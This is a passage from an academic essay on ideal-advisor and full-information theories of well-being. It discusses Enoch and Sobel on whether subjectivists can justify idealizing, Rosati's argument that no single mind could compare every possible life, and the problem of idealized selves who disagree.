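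That change also helps with an objection in Shemmer (2011), *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Suppose I am about to drink something I dislike, thinking it is gin. My idealized self supposedly wants me to want not to drink it. But if I suddenly lost my desire to drink it without learning anything, my psychology would have changed for no intelligible reason, and Shemmer doubts that my idealized self could reasonably want that. If I instead had all his information, there would be no difference between us. He avoids both problems if he simply wants me not to drink it, since he could then be satisfied if someone warned me or knocked the glass out of my hand.

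Idealization may also distort the advisor's judgement, as Railton concedes. Complete information might change A+'s tastes, and he may be unable to set his new desires aside when he thinks about A. If A+ knew the plot of every novel, he might find stories tedious and see little point in A's reading them. Railton compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures and says we need a theory of the disturbance. But to correct for A+'s boredom, we would have to know what he would want for A if he weren't bored, when we were relying on A+ to tell us what A should seek.

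Johnson objects instead that the advice model connects reasons to advice and not to motivation, and Tubert quotes a similar objection from Sobel. The angry player may not see why she should leave the court, and her calm self has no need to leave, so perhaps no version of her would act on this reason. Tubert replies that it is enough if the reason could move her in some possible situation where her circumstances are the same. The objection matters less for well-being, because leaving can be good for the player even if nothing moves her to go, and whether she should heed her advisor is a separate question.

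Some theorists try to restore the link by asking what would move a person after she had dealt with her advisor. Hyun objects to one such view in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* with the case of Mrs Prideful. If she realized that she was dealing with someone far more rational than herself, she would lose all her ordinary motivations, even the motivation to eat when hungry. The view then implies that she has no reason to eat. Meeting her advisor changes her, just as meeting observers changes the chameleon. Railton's formula avoids this case because A never has to hear what A+ wants.

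### Moral wishes and self-sacrifice

An advisor who understands A's situation perfectly may still want things for A that do A no good. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own convenience, so his desire is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an idealized self might want leisure for himself and hard work for A. Shemmer says we should conclude that the idealized self has a perverse desire to see A suffer, not that hard work is good for A.

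Shemmer objects that requiring the advisor to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Railton has a better answer to the case of leisure and hard work. A+ has to imagine being in A's place himself, so if he chose hard work, he would be choosing it for himself.

The idealized self still has moral concerns when he imagines himself in A's place. Heathwood describes a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill you. You decide that each of the five matters as much as you do, and you pull the lever. An idealized self with the same moral outlook might want you to pull it. On Railton's formula, pulling the lever would then be good for you, so it would not be a sacrifice. A person could give up her own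 good only through ignorance or bad reasoning.

Railton partly separates morality from a person's good. He allows that cruel or philistine pursuits might be part of someone's non-moral good, and says we can object to them on moral or aesthetic grounds instead. But his formula doesn't exclude A+'s own moral wishes.

Heathwood's actual-desire theory can count dying in the trolley case as a sacrifice by adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime, since dying prevents you from satisfying any more. It has more trouble with a smaller sacrifice. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will eat it. Your craving lasts all evening, but you still prefer that your friend had it. You seem to have given something up even though you got what you most wanted.

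Sidgwick's restriction to what a man desires for himself would exclude your wish for your friend. Heathwood thinks that counting only desires about oneself excludes too much, because a devoted fan can benefit when her team wins, though her desire is about the team. He looks instead at how a person wants something. If you give up the slice from duty and feel no attraction to the outcome, you want that outcome only in the behavioural sense, and on his view getting it doesn't benefit you. An ideal-advisor theorist could likewise count only what the advisor finds genuinely appealing. This helps with sacrifices made from duty, but less with those made from love, since a generous person may find her friend's enjoyment genuinely appealing.

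We could also ask the advisor to compare outcomes in which everyone else does equally well. This is a more thorough version of Mill's condition that judges set moral obligation aside. If your friend would get an equally good slice either way, your advisor would want you to eat this one. If the five workers were safe either way, she would want you to live. By this test, giving up the slice or your life is a real sacrifice, even if she wants you to make it. The test also doesn't require a prior definition of well-being.

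An ideal-advisor theory is harder to apply when other people's lives are part of a person's own good. A father may want his daughter to recover from an illness both for her sake and because his own life would go badly without her. If we hold her health constant, we leave out something that matters greatly to his good. If we let it vary, his advisor's preference will reflect both his good and hers, and we would need another way to tell how much of the preference concerns each.

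## Whether a theory that grounds value in desire can justify idealizing

Theorists began to idealize because counting every actual desire gave the wrong answer about the glass of bleach, and Railton added an advisor because full information alone gave the wrong answer about film times. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles a subjectivist to make changes like these. If desires make things good for people, there is an obvious reason to look at the desires they have, but a subjectivist needs a further reason to look at the desires they would have under better conditions. Enoch thought that almost every candidate reason either fails or gives up subjectivism.

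### The watch and the time

Enoch's main analogy, which Sobel quotes in order to answer it, is about telling the time. Someone who checks the time on her watch can make the watch more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading instead determined the time, a reading of ten past four would make it ten past four, even with a dying battery. A new battery might change the reading but couldn't make it more correct.

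The argument from this analogy runs roughly as follows.

1. According to subjectivism, a person's desires make things good for her. They don't detect a goodness that was there already.
2. We normally improve a procedure so that its results will match a truth that doesn't depend on the procedure.
3. If desires make things good, there is no such truth about her good for improved desires to match.
4. So subjectivists can't idealize for the normal reason.
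5. They have no other reason that is compatible with subjectivism.
6. So their idealization is either an ad hoc way to avoid embarrassing verdicts or an admission that value is independent of desire.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which Enoch supports by going through the reasons he could find in the literature. He also thinks that subjectivists can't go back to actual desires, since a theory that counts all actual desires gets particular cases badly wrong.

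### Four reasons for idealizing

As the watch example shows, a subjectivist can't justify idealizing by claiming that informed desires track a person's good more reliably than uninformed ones, though an objectivist can.

One might defend idealizing on the grounds that informed desires give better verdicts about what is good for a person. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they always give the right verdict, but replies that this isn't enough, because many theories could fit the same verdicts. For example, a theory could say that whatever a person wants is good for her, except bleach, cherry pie if she is allergic to it, and marriage to anyone she will quarrel with. We could lengthen the list until it matched every verdict, and the theory still wouldn't explain why those things are exceptions. The comparison is a little unfair to full-information theories, which use one condition instead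 of a list, but Enoch seems to think that their simplicity doesn't provide this explanation.

David Lewis had suggested a reason for idealizing, based on how people already justify their judgements of value. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their reactions more as they learn more about it. We also defer most readily to people's desires in matters of taste, where they usually know what they are choosing. Enoch accepts this description but explains it by saying that ordinary people are unreflective realists about value. They imagine an option fully for the same reason that they walk round a house before buying it, to find out what is already true of it. They may be wrong to think of value in this way, but if they do, their habits don't show that informed desire makes things good.

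A theorist can also concede that people think of value as independent of desire, deny that such value exists, and offer informed desire as the closest replacement. We revised the idea of solidity in a similar way. People once supposed that a solid table was completely filled with matter. When physics showed that it was mostly empty space, we kept calling it solid because it still supported the things placed on it.

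Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against this revisionary reason, and he concludes only that non-revisionary theories can't justify their idealizations. As Sobel points out, this weakens the conclusion a good deal, since Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their accounts in a revisionary spirit. But a subjectivist who thinks our ordinary idea of a person's good needs no revision still has to answer Enoch's argument.

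### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the most obvious reason to idealize, which is that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Desires she forms without such an idea are not, in Sobel's phrase, "for the option as it is".

Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. We would have her clear her palate between samples, make sure she was about equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoiled the first one. We could run the test double-blind, so nobody involved knew which flavour she was tasting. These precautions let her taste what each ice cream is really like. We don't choose them to favour a particular flavour, and they don't presuppose that one flavour is best for her whatever she likes.

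The tasting does track how each flavour tastes to her, which is independent of her preferences but is not a fact about value. Sobel can therefore accept that improving a procedure should bring it closer to some independent truth, while denying that this truth has to be about what is good for her. The watch analogy leaves out this possibility. If a watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing else for the reading to get right, but a person can be wrong about what the thing she desires is like.

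Sobel also explains why this kind of mistake should matter to a subjectivist. On the most natural version of the view, whether getting X benefits a person depends on whether she wants X, so we need to know whether X is what she wants. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart is imagining a happy marriage, quite different from the one she would get. Sobel allows that we can still correctly say she wants to marry him, but he claims that her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage would really be like, which is what people mean when they say afterwards that it wasn't what they really wanted.

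He also doubts that full-information theorists were trying to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone who had already decided on the answers would be unlikely to choose such an obscure test. I find this less convincing, because an obscure test is easy to rig. Heathwood notes that desire theorists who have accepted idealization are tempted to appeal to it whenever a problem arises. For example, they may hope that no fully informed person would want to count blades of grass, and they can keep hoping this because nobody can check.

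Enoch begins his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that theorists who reduce value to our responses rarely count all our actual responses. Sobel has a good answer to this when information would remove a desire, as in the sweetheart example, because the desire was for something she was never going to get.

The case of pineapple is harder for Sobel. A man who has never tasted pineapple, but would love it, doesn't want it under any description, so he has no mistaken desire to correct. If getting something benefits a person only when he wants it, pineapple apparently won't benefit this man. Sobel gives authority to the desires that accurate information would sustain and also to new desires it would create, and he needs a separate reason for counting the new ones.

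Sobel finds a justification for idealizing in Railton's demand that a person's good not be alien to him. Sobel says that if he would like butter pecan ice cream when he tried it, then it suits him, even if he doesn't want it now. Parents appeal to the same connection when they tell a child to try something because she might like it.

Enoch had argued that this demand favours actual desires, because what is good for me has to suit me as I am, not some better-informed version of me. He also thought that nobody would idealize if actual desires gave the right verdicts. His case against idealizing depends heavily on the first claim, because he allows that better verdicts would be reason enough to idealize if the motives for subjectivism didn't already favour actual desires.

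Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and that it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the advice might give her desires that seemed threateningly alien. People also feel alienated from some of their actual desires, as a smoker may from his craving, so a theory that counted every actual desire would be a poor way to avoid alienation. The reply seems right about restaurants, where the advice changes the visitor very little. It doesn't show that every desire she would have with complete information would be equally familiar to her.

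Enoch and Sobel both assume that we understand what it is for something to suit a person. In *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that there is no satisfactory statement of this idea, which others have called the "beating heart" of subjectivism. If he is right, Enoch can't use the idea to make actual desires the default, and Sobel can't use it to count the pineapple as good for someone.

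### What accurate information leaves uncorrected

Sobel's reason supports giving a person information, including what an experience would feel like. In one way this is less than full-information theories require, since the ice cream taster doesn't need to know the chemistry of vanilla. Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs, and Lewis that her powers of imagination be completely accurate. But even an accurate idea of every option may be too much to require, as Sobel argued in 1994.

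His reason supports better logic when logic improves a person's idea of an option. The mathematician who wants to spend ten years proving an unprovable theorem imagines a proof at the end. If she saw that there could be no proof, she would know what those years would really be like. The man who sets out too late for his train has made a different mistake. His idea of catching the train is accurate, and he still wants to catch it. The principle that someone who wants an end should take effective means to it is enough to explain where he went wrong.

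Calm helps in a similar way when agitation distorts what a person imagines. A furious driver may picture frightening another driver but not the crash he could cause. If he pictures the crash in full and still wants to cause it, calming him down would change his desire without correcting any belief or mental image behind it.

The requirement that the taster be equally hungry for each flavour looks like a counterexample, since hunger can make her like a flavour more without giving her a false idea of it. Sobel could reply that ice cream on an empty stomach and ice cream after a large dinner are different options, and that we should test her in the state in which she will eat it. The driver's rage is harder to treat this way, because he will have to live with the crash long after the rage has gone.

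The appeal to accuracy gives even less reason to require coherence. A woman who has lived in Rome, Lisbon and Oslo, and knows exactly what each is like, might prefer Rome to Lisbon, Lisbon to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. Each preference is for the option as it is, so Sobel's argument gives her no basis for choosing which one to give up. The same is true of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, having preferred the larger sum when both were a month away. She may understand both sums correctly. Picturing tomorrow more vividly might remove the temptation, but it might not, and a temptation that survived would count as one of her informed desires. So Sobel's reason justifies correcting ignorance and some bad reasoning, but not bias as such.

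Sobel mentions another reason, in the spirit of Hume, that would justify a little more idealizing. On this view, reason's task is to discover what is true and false, and desires are neither. If a person forms her desires with complete and accurate information, reason has influenced them as far as it can. This would justify giving her every truth, including every logical consequence of what she knows, even if it doesn't bear on what an option would be like. It still wouldn't justify removing rage or inconsistent preferences unless they rested on a factual mistake.

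It also assumes that the desires of a more rational person have more authority. In a passage Sobel discusses, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer objects that this assumption uses a normative notion to justify the idealization, so it can't fully support a theory meant to avoid unexplained norms. Sobel sets this reason for idealizing aside because it is further from what subjectivists have had in mind.

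A subjectivist who wants to include calm or coherence in the idealization needs another reason for requiring them. Arthur Ripstein argued that there are so many possible constraints on idealization that we can't choose among them without looking at their results. Sobel's appeal to tasting answers this objection for information, but the objection still has force against a theorist who requires calm because it excludes desires formed in road rage and then makes an exception for grief.

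In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders have missed how much the roles of idealization can differ. He thinks subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

### Keeping a person's actual desires

Some subjectivists prefer to ground value in actual desires and explain mistakes without idealizing those desires. The thirsty woman, for example, wants the contents of the glass only as a means to quenching her thirst, so we can call her choice a mistake without asking what anyone would want under better conditions.

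Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, defends a theory of this kind about reasons for action, against an idealizing theory by the philosopher Marko Jurjako. On Reitsma's theory, basic desires, such as thirst, give people reasons, and an instrumental principle extends those reasons to whatever would in fact satisfy the desires. Reitsma imagines a traveller in a hurry who takes the most direct road, not knowing that traffic or flooding will slow him down. He reasoned faultlessly from what he knew, but the longer road was the advisable one because it would have got him there sooner. The facts bear on what he should do because they determine which road serves his desire, and explaining this doesn't require imagining that he knows them.

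For the same reason, this approach avoids the conditional fallacy. We don't have to remove someone's ignorance before we can say that looking up the film times is good for her, and solving the problem is good for the astronomer because she actually wants to solve it.

Hubin proposed to rely on actual intrinsic desires, and Enoch objected that counting some desires and not others needs a reason, just as idealization does. I think there is one. The woman would say that she wanted the glass only for the water, so her own desires already put the water first. Counting both desires would also count one want twice.

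But the distinction between basic and derived desires doesn't always help. In one of Heathwood's examples, someone wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski, and then has to cancel her trip. The snow does her no good when it comes, as the theory predicts. But Heathwood also imagines a father who wants to see straight A's on his son's report card. Getting them seems good for the father, even though he may want them only as a means to something else.

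The theory has more difficulty when a person is mistaken in what they want for its own sake. It can explain why eating the cherry pie is bad for someone with an allergy by adding up all the desires that eating it would frustrate. But in the case of the woman and her sweetheart, Hubin's approach would treat her later disappointment as evidence that she never had an intrinsic desire for that marriage. This is plausible if she wanted companionship all along, but less so if she wanted to marry this particular man whatever happened. In that case, we have to weigh her disappointment against her satisfied desire.

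The untried pineapple is the clearest gap, because the man has no desire that eating it would satisfy. We could attribute to him a more general desire, to eat things he will enjoy, and treat eating pineapple as a means to that. This works for people who have such a desire, but someone set in his ways may not have it. If we insist that everyone has it, and that people want particular foods only for the sake of enjoyment, we have moved most of the way from a desire theory to hedonism.

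Eden Lin (2019), in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*, also defends basing welfare on actual attitudes. A subjectivist who agrees could count the pineapple as good for the man by asking how he would feel about it in the life in which he eats it. In that life he only has to eat the pineapple and enjoy it, and he need not be fully informed or especially rational.

This would also handle a case that troubles simple idealizing theories. Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarks that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, since he would need to train his palate first. He might want it if he were fully informed, but he wouldn't want it if he were given it tonight, so on the proposal it wouldn't be good for him. The drawback is that getting a thing can produce the desire for it. If someone takes Parfit's addictive drug, she will want an injection every morning, so the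 proposal seems to imply that each injection is good for her.

Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, rejects idealization and holds that only actual attitudes should count, but that they remain open to criticism. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to oppression, are a severe test of this approach. A girl whose village keeps girls out of school may not want to go. Idealizers can ask what she would want if she had formed her preferences freely. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that using such conditions to erase or replace her attitudes is a mistake. He thinks a subjectivism without them can explain why her well-being isn't limited to getting what she has learned to want. One explanation might be that she would love school once she was there, much as the man would love pineapple.

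The dispute is still open. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends informed preferences, including against the objection in economics that reconstructing them is infeasible. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) discusses Richard Arneson, who gave up a subjectivist theory of welfare for an objectivist one, and lists adaptive preferences and false beliefs among the difficulties for subjectivism. An objectivist can treat desires as evidence of what is good for people, and can idealize them to make that evidence more reliable.

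## Whether one mind could know and compare every possible life

It is hard to have an accurate idea of every option when the options are whole lives. The young monk in Crisp's example could stay in the monastery, cook or garden, and his advisor has to know what each life would be like for him. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this a "bird's-eye point of view" and argues that the idea of someone occupying it is incoherent. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the full-information approach "unworkable" for similar reasons.

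Even the monk's present life is hard for an advisor to know, because his experience of it depends partly on his never having known anything else. An advisor who remembered ten years in a restaurant kitchen could move into the same cell and keep the same hours, but she would find the silence a relief after the kitchen, or miss the noise, while the monk does neither.

The argument against the ideal advisor generalizes from cases like this.

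1. To tell which of two lives would be better for a person, her advisor has to know what living each of them would be like.
2. For some lives, only someone with particular traits and experiences can know this.
3. The traits and experiences needed for one life can exclude those needed for another.
4. So no single mind can know what all the lives open to a person would be like.
5. A full-information theory requires an advisor who knows this.
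6. So the advisor it requires is impossible.

Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's theory as he first formulates it. In his summary, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time to compare them.

A full-information theory can appeal to an advisor, A+, who will never exist and who has more time and memory than any human being, just as physicists reason about frictionless planes. The theory has a more serious problem if its description of A+ is contradictory. On David Lewis's standard account of conditionals about what would happen, any conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true. If A+ is impossible, it is true that she would want the monk to stay if she existed, and also true that she would want him to leave. The theory would then imply that staying and leaving are both good for him, as is everything else.

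### Descriptions and recovered memories

Sobel considered two ways for the advisor to learn about the lives. On the report model, she receives a full and accurate description of each one. This seems to avoid the clash between lives, since she can read about the monastery after reading about the kitchen. But Sobel holds that a person must experience some lives to evaluate them. Descriptions usually work by comparing something new with things the reader already knows. A man who has never loved anyone could understand every word of a widow's account of her grief without learning much about what it was like.

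Alternatively, the advisor could live the lives herself. If she simply lived one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next, as in the example of the kitchen and the monastery. crazy88 and a co-author describe the amnesia model, which Sobel considered the most plausible way round this problem. The advisor lives one of the person's possible lives, then loses all memory of it before living the next. Once she has lived them all, all her memories return and she compares the lives.

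Forgetting serves the same purpose here as clearing the palate in the ice cream test that Sobel later used to defend idealization. But lives are harder to sample than flavours. Norlin (1995) points out that a person ends up with the same tastes whether she eats liquorice ice cream or peach. Living one life instead of another often does change a person's tastes, and when the advisor's memories return, she has to judge the lives by some set of tastes.

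Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it without memories of other lives. Suppose the advisor has lived as a contented monk and as a jazz drummer, and then recovers both sets of memories. The monk's evenings may now seem empty to her, though they never did when she was living them. She remembers everything that happened in them, but from a point of view she didn't have as the monk.

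People can already do a modest version of this task. A woman of fifty can remember how much a birthday party mattered to her at six, without wanting one now, and can usually say whether she was happy as a child. Her memory may mislead her, but it isn't worthless. Sobel's objection therefore shows that the amnesia model might fail, but some comparisons from memory could still succeed. But a theory that defines a person's good by the advisor's verdict needs more than a fair chance of success, because an advisor who misjudges what a life was like isn't fully informed.

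Sobel also argues that the process might drive the advisor insane, since she would remember dying many times over. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author reply that perhaps any advisor similar enough to the person to set the standard for her good would go mad. The stipulation would then leave no suitable advisor. This objection seems weaker than the one about memory, because it depends on how human minds happen to work, and Railton has already given A+ unlimited powers of imagination. Adding mental resilience would be a small further change, but every such change makes A+ less like A.

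### Rosati's attentive and obtuse lives

Rosati's argument would apply even to an advisor with a perfect memory. Norlin recounts her example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". The choice partly concerns which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. If a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable she makes them, but also has to appreciate how easy life is for someone who doesn't notice their discomfort. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person.

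An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like", as Norlin puts it, that she would have no character of her own to make her prefer either. Sobel's models raise doubts about whether one mind could receive all the information in a usable form, and Rosati's example about whether that mind would still have any basis for a preference.

Murphy quotes a similar remark by Sobel, that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this remark with an objection to Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and critics objected that these choosers were too "unencumbered" by the particular circumstances that make choice possible.

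The advisor could instead keep the actual person's character. She could then prefer one life to the other, but she might not appreciate both fairly. An attentive woman's advisor might recoil from the obtuse life, while an obtuse woman's advisor might find the sympathy in the attentive life exhausting. This may not matter for an adult whose character is settled, since the theory is about what is good for her. It matters more for a twelve-year-old girl who could still grow up to be either kind of woman.

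Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown the advisor to be impossible. He says she can only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems. Real people sometimes change from one of these characters to the other. A man who was oblivious at twenty-five and considerate at forty-five may remember how restful it was not to care what anyone thought, and still prefer his present life. Rosati could reply that the man only partly appreciates his old life and is judging it as a considerate person. That reply is fair, but it supports her conclusion only for an advisor who appreciates both lives completely, and doesn't show that someone who partly grasps both can't choose sensibly.

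Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, puts more weight on the connection between what people know and what moves them. He finds it undeniably attractive to tie a person's good to her own motivations, and he recognizes the thought that people judge better when they know more. Full-information theories are meant to respect both ideas by improving a person's cognition and seeing how her motivations respond, which assumes that the two are separable. But if learning what the obtuse life is like means becoming obtuse, learning it changes her motivations directly. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, Loeb says that the informed counterpart would be so different from the person that it is hard to see how his motivations could be relevant to her good. Loeb could therefore grant that such a counterpart exists and still call the theories "untenable".

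### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul found a related problem in choices that real people face, such as whether to have a child. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* describes the method of choosing that Paul criticizes. In this method, a woman judges what having a child would be like and how valuable that experience would be to her. She judges continuing with her present life in the same way, then compares the two.

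Paul argues that the woman can't make the judgements about having a child. The experience is transformative, which means it would teach her something she can't learn in any other way and might change what she cares about. Until she has a child, she doesn't know what it would be like for her, so she can't assign it a value.

Paul's argument is about what a person can work out before having an experience, while Sobel's is about whether anyone could have the knowledge that defines her good. If an ideal advisor were possible, the advisor could already have had the experience, and the actual woman's ignorance would not be a problem for the theory. But Paul's argument supports a premise Sobel needs to reject the report model, namely that some knowledge requires experience.

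An obvious reply is that the woman can rely on other people's experience. *Uncomfortable Decisions* notes that people facing this choice are likely to look at data on whether children make people happy and to talk to new parents. She doesn't have to know what parenthood feels like to use this evidence. Suppose she concludes from it that she has a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of one worth −5. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If she values her present life at 4, she should have the child.

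The arithmetic handles her ignorance well, but the change in her values less well. Parents answer surveys based on the preferences that parenthood gave them. Someone who joined a cult might also come to love it and report a 10, but that wouldn't reassure her friends. To use the reports, the woman has to decide how much satisfying her future preferences should count against satisfying her present ones, which she can't learn from more reports.

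Another reply is that Paul equivocates on "knowing what it is like", because such knowledge comes in degrees. A woman who brought up her younger brothers knows a good deal about looking after a child, though not everything a mother knows. Paul's argument works only if she lacks the knowledge she needs to decide whether to have a child, and her partial knowledge may be enough. This reply works better for parenthood than for experiences unlike anything in a person's past.

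She may also care about more than how her life will feel. If she wants a child because she hopes somebody will take over the family farm, she can judge how likely that is without knowing what motherhood is like. Desire theories have room for such reasons, since they let people benefit from things other than experiences. Paul herself suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. An ideal advisor could want her to make that discovery, just as one could want the astronomer to solve her problem.

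### How much first-hand knowledge a comparison needs

Testimony is enough for some comparisons between lives. A woman can tell that five years of teaching would be better for her than five years in a labour camp, though she has tried neither. She can rely on survivors' accounts because the difference is so large that mistakes about the details wouldn't change the ranking. First-hand knowledge matters more when the lives are close in value, as two decent careers might be. A theorist could say that neither life is better in some of these pairs and leave them unranked. But if the advisor has to rank every pair, premise 1 does support the demand for experience.

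Knowing what something is like also differs from knowing how someone would respond to it. A man's sister may know that he would love pineapple even if she is allergic to it and has never tasted it. This suggests a better version of the report model, in which the advisor learns how the person would feel about each life while living it. She could understand that without having lived the life herself.

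*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends the view that how you feel about a life while leading it counts towards how good it is for you, and that how you would have felt about it had you never led it is irrelevant. Your preferences between two lives therefore don't determine which is better. If a monk could either stay a monk or leave to become a drummer, his contentment would count in the first life and his excitement in the second, so nobody would have to appreciate both at once.

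Someone still has to compare the results. Suppose a woman would rate her life 7 out of 10 if she became attentive, and 8 if she became obtuse. The obtuse life may be better for her, or obtuse people may be easier to please. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defended a nineteenth-century view that comparing well-being across one person's possible lives raises the same problem as comparing it between people. This makes the problem familiar but no easier. We get rough answers about how two people's happiness compares by listening to them and watching how they behave, without supposing that anybody could be both of them.

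crazy88 and the co-author suggest dividing the work among many selves. They take the idea from Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model and intend it partly for cases where a person's idealized selves at different times disagree. Several versions of a person, who have developed along different paths, vote on what is good for her and trade votes with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member can compare her own life with all the others either, and she may overvalue or undervalue parts of it. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could also produce "a vote by the mad". The two writers concede that the lack of experience might be fatal to a definition of a person's good. They propose the parliament as a way of estimating it, for which imperfect members may be good enough.

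### Requiring less information

Theorists can avoid many of these difficulties by giving up the requirement of full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the options. Rosati might accept a theory that required the advisor to know only what a person can know. She describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

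Fumagalli makes a similar retreat. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He calls the ideal version "untenable" and defends the informed one. He allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. For example, the woman with the bleach needs only one fact, while someone deciding whether to emigrate needs many more and should probably visit the country first.

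The theorist must then say how much information is enough. A natural standard, that further information wouldn't change what a person wants, depends on what she would want if she knew more. It therefore reintroduces the better-informed self that Fumagalli hoped to do without.

Shemmer instead defends as coherent an interpretation of Railton's theory that restricts the advice: the advisor can want something for the actual self only if she could justify it to him, or to someone he has reason to trust. The justification has to start from goals the actual self has or should have, and use information that is publicly available, at least in principle. Shemmer claims in a note that this interpretation escapes the impossibility argument, but he doesn't explain how. Presumably the advisor no longer needs to live every life, because what she learned privately by doing so couldn't support her advice.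 Shemmer adds that even a fully informed self learns something from each further moment of life, so her desires may keep changing and can't be a fixed basis for advice.

Shemmer recognizes that the restriction has a serious drawback. He imagines being in the mood for an action film and seeing the latest James Bond. Although it is a good action film, he has a terrible time. He would have loved a serious drama. His advisor knows this from experience, but no public information about the film would have given him a reason to want the drama, because he wanted a good action film and got one. On Shemmer's interpretation, the drama therefore wasn't better for him, though it seems obvious that it was.

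A defender could say that the man also wanted to enjoy his evening, and that if he had walked out of the last three action films he saw, he had good evidence that he wouldn't enjoy this one. Shemmer considers appeals to pleasure circular, because he expects a desire theory to explain what pleasure is. But people can want to enjoy themselves before anyone has explained enjoyment, and a desire theory can count that desire like any other. As with the pineapple, this reply works only if the man has the desire. It also requires some evidence about his tastes, so it won't help with a pleasure unlike anything he has known.

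Norlin thinks that the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of detail for anyone who already ties a person's good to her own point of view. But the choice makes a large difference in the monk's case. If he has lived in the monastery so long that he can no longer imagine any other life, an advisor limited to what he can know won't know the lives he has missed.

The phrase "all she is capable of knowing" is also ambiguous. A young woman may be capable of learning what the attentive life is like or what the obtuse life is like, but not both. Suppose she could also learn what it is like to be a nurse, whether she becomes attentive or obtuse. One limited advisor would know about nursing and the attentive life, and another about nursing and the obtuse life. Neither could learn anything more without losing something she knows, and they might disagree about whether the young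 woman should become a nurse.

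## Whether idealization gives a single answer

Even if idealized selves are possible and each knows enough to give sensible advice, a person could have several who disagree, as the young woman's two advisors might disagree about nursing. The definitions from Sidgwick to Railton depend on what someone would want if he were informed, as if there were only one informed version of him. If there are many, and they want different things, the theory doesn't yet determine what is good for him.

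If two of a person's informed selves give opposite advice about emigrating, an objectivist can conclude that at least one has made a mistake and look for it, as she would with witnesses who disagree. A subjectivist can't appeal to an independent fact about the person's good to settle which self is right, because on his view, as Sobel stresses, the person's desires ground her good and don't merely track it.

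### Where the different selves come from

Idealization can give different answers depending on when in a person's life it starts. Suppose that at twenty-five a woman wants to spend her life at sea, and would still want to if she knew exactly what it was like. At sixty she wants a garden and old neighbours, and more information wouldn't change that either. Idealizing her at each age produces two selves with different wishes for the same life. Because people's outlooks change over time, each person has many idealized selves, and some of them may give conflicting advice. This is the "too many voices" objection, which crazy88 and a co-author list as the first of four that Sobel raised in 1994.

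The conflict doesn't affect every choice. Her lunch at twenty-five hardly matters to her at sixty. But if she sells her share of the family house to buy a boat, she may not have a garden when she is older.

A defender can reply that fully informed selves at different times would agree, because each would know everything the others know, including what each of them wants. But the young woman can know that she will love her garden at sixty without caring about gardens now. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, the claim that the selves would agree is substantive and needs its own defence.

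Idealized versions of a person can also disagree because they learned the facts in a different order, even if they all started from the same moment. Someone who learns to play the cello before she hears much chamber music may come to love the music, but if she hears it first, she may find it dull and never take up the cello.

The way the facts are presented also matters. Velleman's professor might accept a long drive if it is described by the day but refuse it if it is described by the year. Learning all the facts at once would remove any effect of order, but the professor would still have to think of the drive by the day, by the year or in some other way, and that could change the decision.

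Finally, selves who learn the same facts in the same order and under the same descriptions may differ because they reason by different standards. Suppose a woman believes that only her own experiences affect how well her life goes, but would refuse a lifetime of pleasant illusions. She can make her views consistent by giving up the refusal, if she puts more trust in general principles, or by giving up the principle, if she puts more trust in judgements about particular cases. Neither choice involves a mistake in logic.

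### The hermit and the host

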